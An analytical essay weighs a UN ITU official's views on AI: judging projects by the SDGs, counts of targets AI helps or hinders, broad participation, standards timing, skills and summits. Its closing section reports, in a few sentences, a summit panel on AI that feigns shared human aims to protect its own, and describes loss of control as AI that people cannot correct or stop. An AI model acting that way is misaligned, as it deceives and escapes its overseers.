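Werner supports judging projects by the SDGs partly because it saves time. In 2023 he told IoT For All that people could otherwise argue all day about what is good. He called the goals "a kind of lighthouse" and "a pretty good starting point", but said they would not solve everything. He was more confident in his interview for Huawei's *AI governance is too important to leave to the experts* (2023), where he called the framework "implementable and measurable".

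*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a paper that offers policymakers a method for judging AI systems, uses the SDGs for much the same reason. No other list of social aims is as widely accepted, although the goals were not written with AI governance in mind. That is a good reason for a UN programme with a small staff to use them, since governments would need years to negotiate a replacement.

The goals are less useful when a project helps one of them and harms another. AI can match electricity demand to sunny and windy hours, for example, but data centres use a great deal of electricity. The 17 SDGs are not ranked, and they include no rule for how much of one a country may give up for another. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for "planet-centered" AI, objects for this reason to assessing AI one target at a time. An application can also serve a goal and still be wrong on other grounds.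 A system that tracked every citizen's movements might serve the health goal by slowing an epidemic, but it would greatly reduce privacy.

Werner partly fills the gap by asking whether an application works equally well for women and men, for children and the elderly, for people with different skin colours or disabilities, and in places without reliable electricity. These questions help identify products that work poorly for some users. They are less useful for identifying products that work well for every user but harm other people, such as software that improves a call centre in one country and puts people out of work in another.

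### The count of 134 targets helped and 59 hindered

Werner gave IoT For All two reasons for thinking that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The first was that more positive uses than negative ones "come across our desk daily". This is weak evidence, because people send AI for Good the uses they are proud of and do not enter harmful ones, such as fraud, in its startup contest.

The second was that "some mappings" of AI's effects on the SDGs show more positive effects than negative ones. Pizzuto's article on Werner's interview in Cannes in early 2023 says that AI could help 134 SDG targets and hinder 59. These numbers are in Pizzuto's own text, not in a quotation from Werner, but Kathy Gibson, a reporter for the South African site IT-Online, heard Werner cite both at an AI fair in Sandton. He also said there that AI is not inherently good or bad.

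The figures come from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020). Its ten authors checked whether published evidence showed AI helping or hindering each of the 169 targets. They served as the experts themselves, dividing up the goals and searching the literature. They recorded a link between AI and a target if they found at least one acceptable study, though most targets had several. A colleague who had not worked on that goal then reviewed the results, and they discussed them until they agreed. They accepted laboratory results and reports from bodies such as the UN as evidence, but not press articles or educated guesses.

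*The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* found possible benefits for 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and possible harms for 59 (35%), so at least 24 targets appear on both lists. In the 2019 preprint, the counts were 128 and 58. The difference is small, but it shows that the totals depend partly on the researchers' search and judgement.

Neither count measures the size of an effect. A program that spots oil spills in satellite images can count as a benefit for the target on marine pollution, and the loss of millions of jobs could also count as harm to a single target. The published totals would still be 134 targets helped and 59 harmed if every benefit were slight and every harm severe.

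Vinuesa and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the evidence. A study with strong methods and widely applicable results counted in full, and a purely theoretical one counted for a quarter. This reduced the positive share from 79% to 71% and the negative share from 35% to 23%. The adjustment gives Werner's case only limited support. The evidence of harm was weaker, but Vinuesa and colleagues warn that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results, and that harms may take longer to detect. Many of the positive studies also used prototypes or small datasets in a laboratory. The paper came out almost three years before ChatGPT, so it cannot settle an argument about the systems people use now.

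Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, tried to score the size of the effects. They took 342 AI uses from 131 papers and rated those they could from −3 to +3. The average was 1.02, a slight benefit. The only negative average they report for a goal was −0.21, for peace, justice and strong institutions, where the uses included misinformation and deceptive chatbots.

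This matches Werner's view of the direction, but the score is not robust. For 221 of the 342 uses, the papers had too little information on impact to justify any rating. One researcher did the scoring, which the team then discussed. The scale also pushes the average up, because a "moderately" positive effect earns +2 but a "moderately" negative one only −1. None of the uses had a direct link to poverty, clean water or gender equality, and the review left out systems that only cities or organisations run.

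AI probably helps more SDG targets than it hinders, but neither study shows whether it does more good than harm overall.

### Who should have a say

Werner's most frequent line is "AI is too important to leave to the experts." In the 2023 interview with Huawei, he said the idea came from the experts themselves. He repeated it to GZERO Media in July 2025 and, American Bazaar reports, on a podcast recorded at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He wants many kinds of people to take part, even athletes, because he thinks technology companies tend to build first and fix problems later.

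Some evidence supports this. Vinuesa and colleagues found only a handful of examples of AI applied to SDG problems in countries without strong AI research. Much of the farming technology, for instance, was in rich countries. A farmer or official from a poorer country might notice at once that a tool needs a constant internet connection. There is also a fairness argument, since AI affects people who had no part in building it. According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres made that argument in Shanghai in July 2026, warning that without international cooperation AI could widen global inequality.

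The main objection to broad forums is that they rarely bind anyone. Leaders from more than 160 countries took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month, Bogdan-Martin said. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, they could share priorities, best practices and lessons learned, which does not oblige a government to do anything. The New Delhi summit's declaration had 92 signatories. *Taking stock*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes a tension between ambitious declarations and the slower work of building institutions to carry them out. Some panellists at an event ITU reported on said "we are nowhere near" the collaboration needed to improve safety.

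The ITU's success with radio spectrum is little help in predicting success with AI. Its member states have agreed binding rules for spectrum, and a country that ignores them risks interference with its own broadcasts and phone calls. With AI, a government that holds its companies back may fear that a rival will overtake them, and it cannot easily check whether the rival is holding back too.

Non-binding forums can still be useful. Vinuesa and colleagues argue that governments need "regulatory insight" before oversight, because rules written without understanding are likely to fail or do harm. Officials from small countries can gain some of that understanding at a meeting in Geneva. The same argument also supports keeping experts involved, and Werner doesn't propose to exclude them. He doesn't say who decides when participants disagree. Artists and companies attend the summit, but the member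 states have the final say at the ITU.

His slogan also suits his employer, because his department has to recruit companies and universities. He would have reason to argue for broad participation even if it achieved little, though that is no reason to reject the argument.

### When to write standards

Werner told Huawei that standards have a "sweet spot", because setting one too early stifles innovation and setting one too late may allow harm. Early on, nobody knows which design will work best, so members may settle on a poor one. Later, companies have already built incompatible products, and each would lose money by changing.

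The right moment to set a standard is hard to recognise while it lasts. Werner told IoT For All that his team once had to catch up on AI about once a year, then every six months, and by 2023 every week. A standard usually takes years, so the right moment may pass before the members finish a draft. This favours standards for things that change slowly, such as how to report a test result. Another good candidate is how an AI agent proves whom it acts for, which the ITU's 2026 focus group is studying. A standard for the inner workings of a particular kind of model could be obsolete by the time it is published.

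Werner suggested that if people had had five years of productive discussion before the dot-com boom, they might have designed the internet with more care for privacy and security, and online bullying might have been less of a problem. He was glad that AI for Good had spent about five years on such questions before generative AI took off. However, those discussions only matter if the companies that built the new systems used them, and he gave no example of one that did.

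He is also optimistic about agreement on AI governance. In the Huawei interview he counted more than 700 guidelines on the subject and contrasted Europe's stress on consumer protection with the American preference for free markets. But he saw "more commonalities than differences", since nobody wants unethical AI or unsafe self-driving cars. Nobody disputes that, but governments disagree about how safe a car must be before it may use public roads, and about who pays when it crashes.

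By July 2025 the ITU and other standards bodies had launched a database of over 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). With so many available, persuading companies to follow the good ones may matter more than writing new ones.

### Skills, access and jobs

American Bazaar quotes Werner as saying on the New Delhi podcast that closing the AI skills gap is "probably the most urgent thing for the global leaders to think about today." Cartwright's better-known account of the conversation, on AI for Good's website, quotes him on the AI summits, mobile payments in Africa and the need for diverse voices. The passages on jobs, open-source AI and the "message to global leaders" are in Cartwright's own words. American Bazaar attributes similar views on these subjects to Werner, so Cartwright probably reflects what he said, but Cartwright's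 wording is not evidence of how strongly Werner holds those views.

Werner's emphasis on skills is fairly new. In 2023 he said the biggest challenge was data. He described meetings where everyone raises a hand when asked who has data, then looks at their shoes when asked who will share it. Developing countries often have no data to share because they first need internet connections and digital records. In July 2025 he spoke of 2.6 billion people offline, and the ITU's estimate has since fallen. As more people get online, it makes sense to ask what they can do there. In Cartwright's article he says that access "must be paired with skills, standards, and safeguards."

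He hopes poorer countries can skip stages of development, as Kenya did when mobile money spread without decades of investment in banks. In July 2026 he told GZERO Media that "edge AI", which runs on or near a user's device instead of in a distant data centre, could do something similar for healthcare, education, translation and disaster response. He added that this would require investment in local languages, digital skills and community-led projects.

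The comparison with mobile money is encouraging but imperfect. Sending money by phone is simple, and customers soon find out if a payment hasn't arrived, but a patient may never find out that an AI health adviser misunderstood a symptom described in Kiswahili. Even if such a tool runs on a small device, somebody has to test it in each language and take responsibility for its mistakes.

American Bazaar describes Werner's "two-brain approach" to AI's effect on work. He uses the positive brain to think of new industries and products that AI makes possible, and the practical brain to notice that new graduates face a tighter job market and that women's jobs in developing countries may be especially exposed. Job losses were already his top concern in 2023, when he said that ChatGPT had made a distant prospect feel close.

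Werner mainly recommends education, which should help people whose jobs change. It will help less if AI learns new tasks as fast as people retrain for them. Governments would then also have to decide how to support people without work, but an ITU official has little standing on tax and welfare policy.

### The AI summits and the risk of losing control

In Cartwright's article, Werner describes how the focus of international AI summits has changed since the first was held in Britain in 2023. He says that governments at that summit "focused heavily on existential risks and guardrails", that the meetings in Korea and France shifted towards innovation, investment and competitiveness, and that recent events in India and Africa have turned to impact. He compares the debate to a pendulum and says AI for Good has tried to stay steady. He made a similar point a year earlier in GZERO Media's *What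 is Artificial Intelligence “good” for?* (2025), where he called the programme "very consistent and true to our original mission" of finding practical applications.

The outline is fair, but it makes safety sound more like a passing phase than it was. At the Korean summit in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) disputes the claim that India left safety and frontier risks behind. Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he knows its work and has a reason to defend it.

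In early 2023, Pizzuto's article described a shift away from "the fear of machines taking over". Britain held its AI safety summit that November, so the fear had returned within the year. This fits Werner's comparison to a pendulum, and opinion could swing back again.

In these interviews, Werner treats losing control of AI mostly as other people's concern. Losing control means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. His own lists of risks include job losses, bias, privacy and the digital divide. He also mentions safety and machines that make decisions, but does not warn that either could lead to catastrophe. Yet he told the Cannes interviewer that AI would probably be "the most transformational event" in history. If he is right, the possible harms should be on a similar scale.

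Some speakers at his summit worry more about AI than he does. In 2023 he promoted an appearance by Stuart Russell, who is well known for warning that humans could lose control of AI. In the Stimson Center's collection of participants' impressions of the 2025 summit, Sudarman describes a panel on AI that pretends to share human aims in order to protect its own. Sudarman calls this "a profound existential threat".

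The SDGs, which UN members adopted in 2015, may partly explain the gap in Werner's remarks, because none of their targets concerns control over AI. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review, lists existential risk as a separate kind of impact, alongside employment, income and inequality. Someone who judges AI by its effect on each SDG target can easily miss a danger that would affect all of them.

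In July 2026 Werner told GZERO Media, "Where you look is where you go," and urged policymakers and companies to invest in useful applications instead of focusing only on risks. But engineers make aircraft safer by studying crashes in detail. Money for useful applications also does little to prevent a loss of control over AI unless some of it pays for research on that problem.

GZERO Media interviewed him again in September 2026 about "the opportunities and risks" of the next phase of AI, and its summary doesn't suggest that his views had changed. Four days later, GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026) reported a much darker message from Guterres, who called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity and warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would lead to catastrophe for humankind.

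Guterres also answers to member states, so working for the UN does not by itself rule out such a warning. But he is the UN's political leader, near the end of his final term, while Werner is on the staff of one of its agencies. Bogdan-Martin, who heads that agency, takes a position between Guterres's and Werner's. At the July summit she told GZERO Media that "the warnings around artificial intelligence are real" and that the opportunities are real too.
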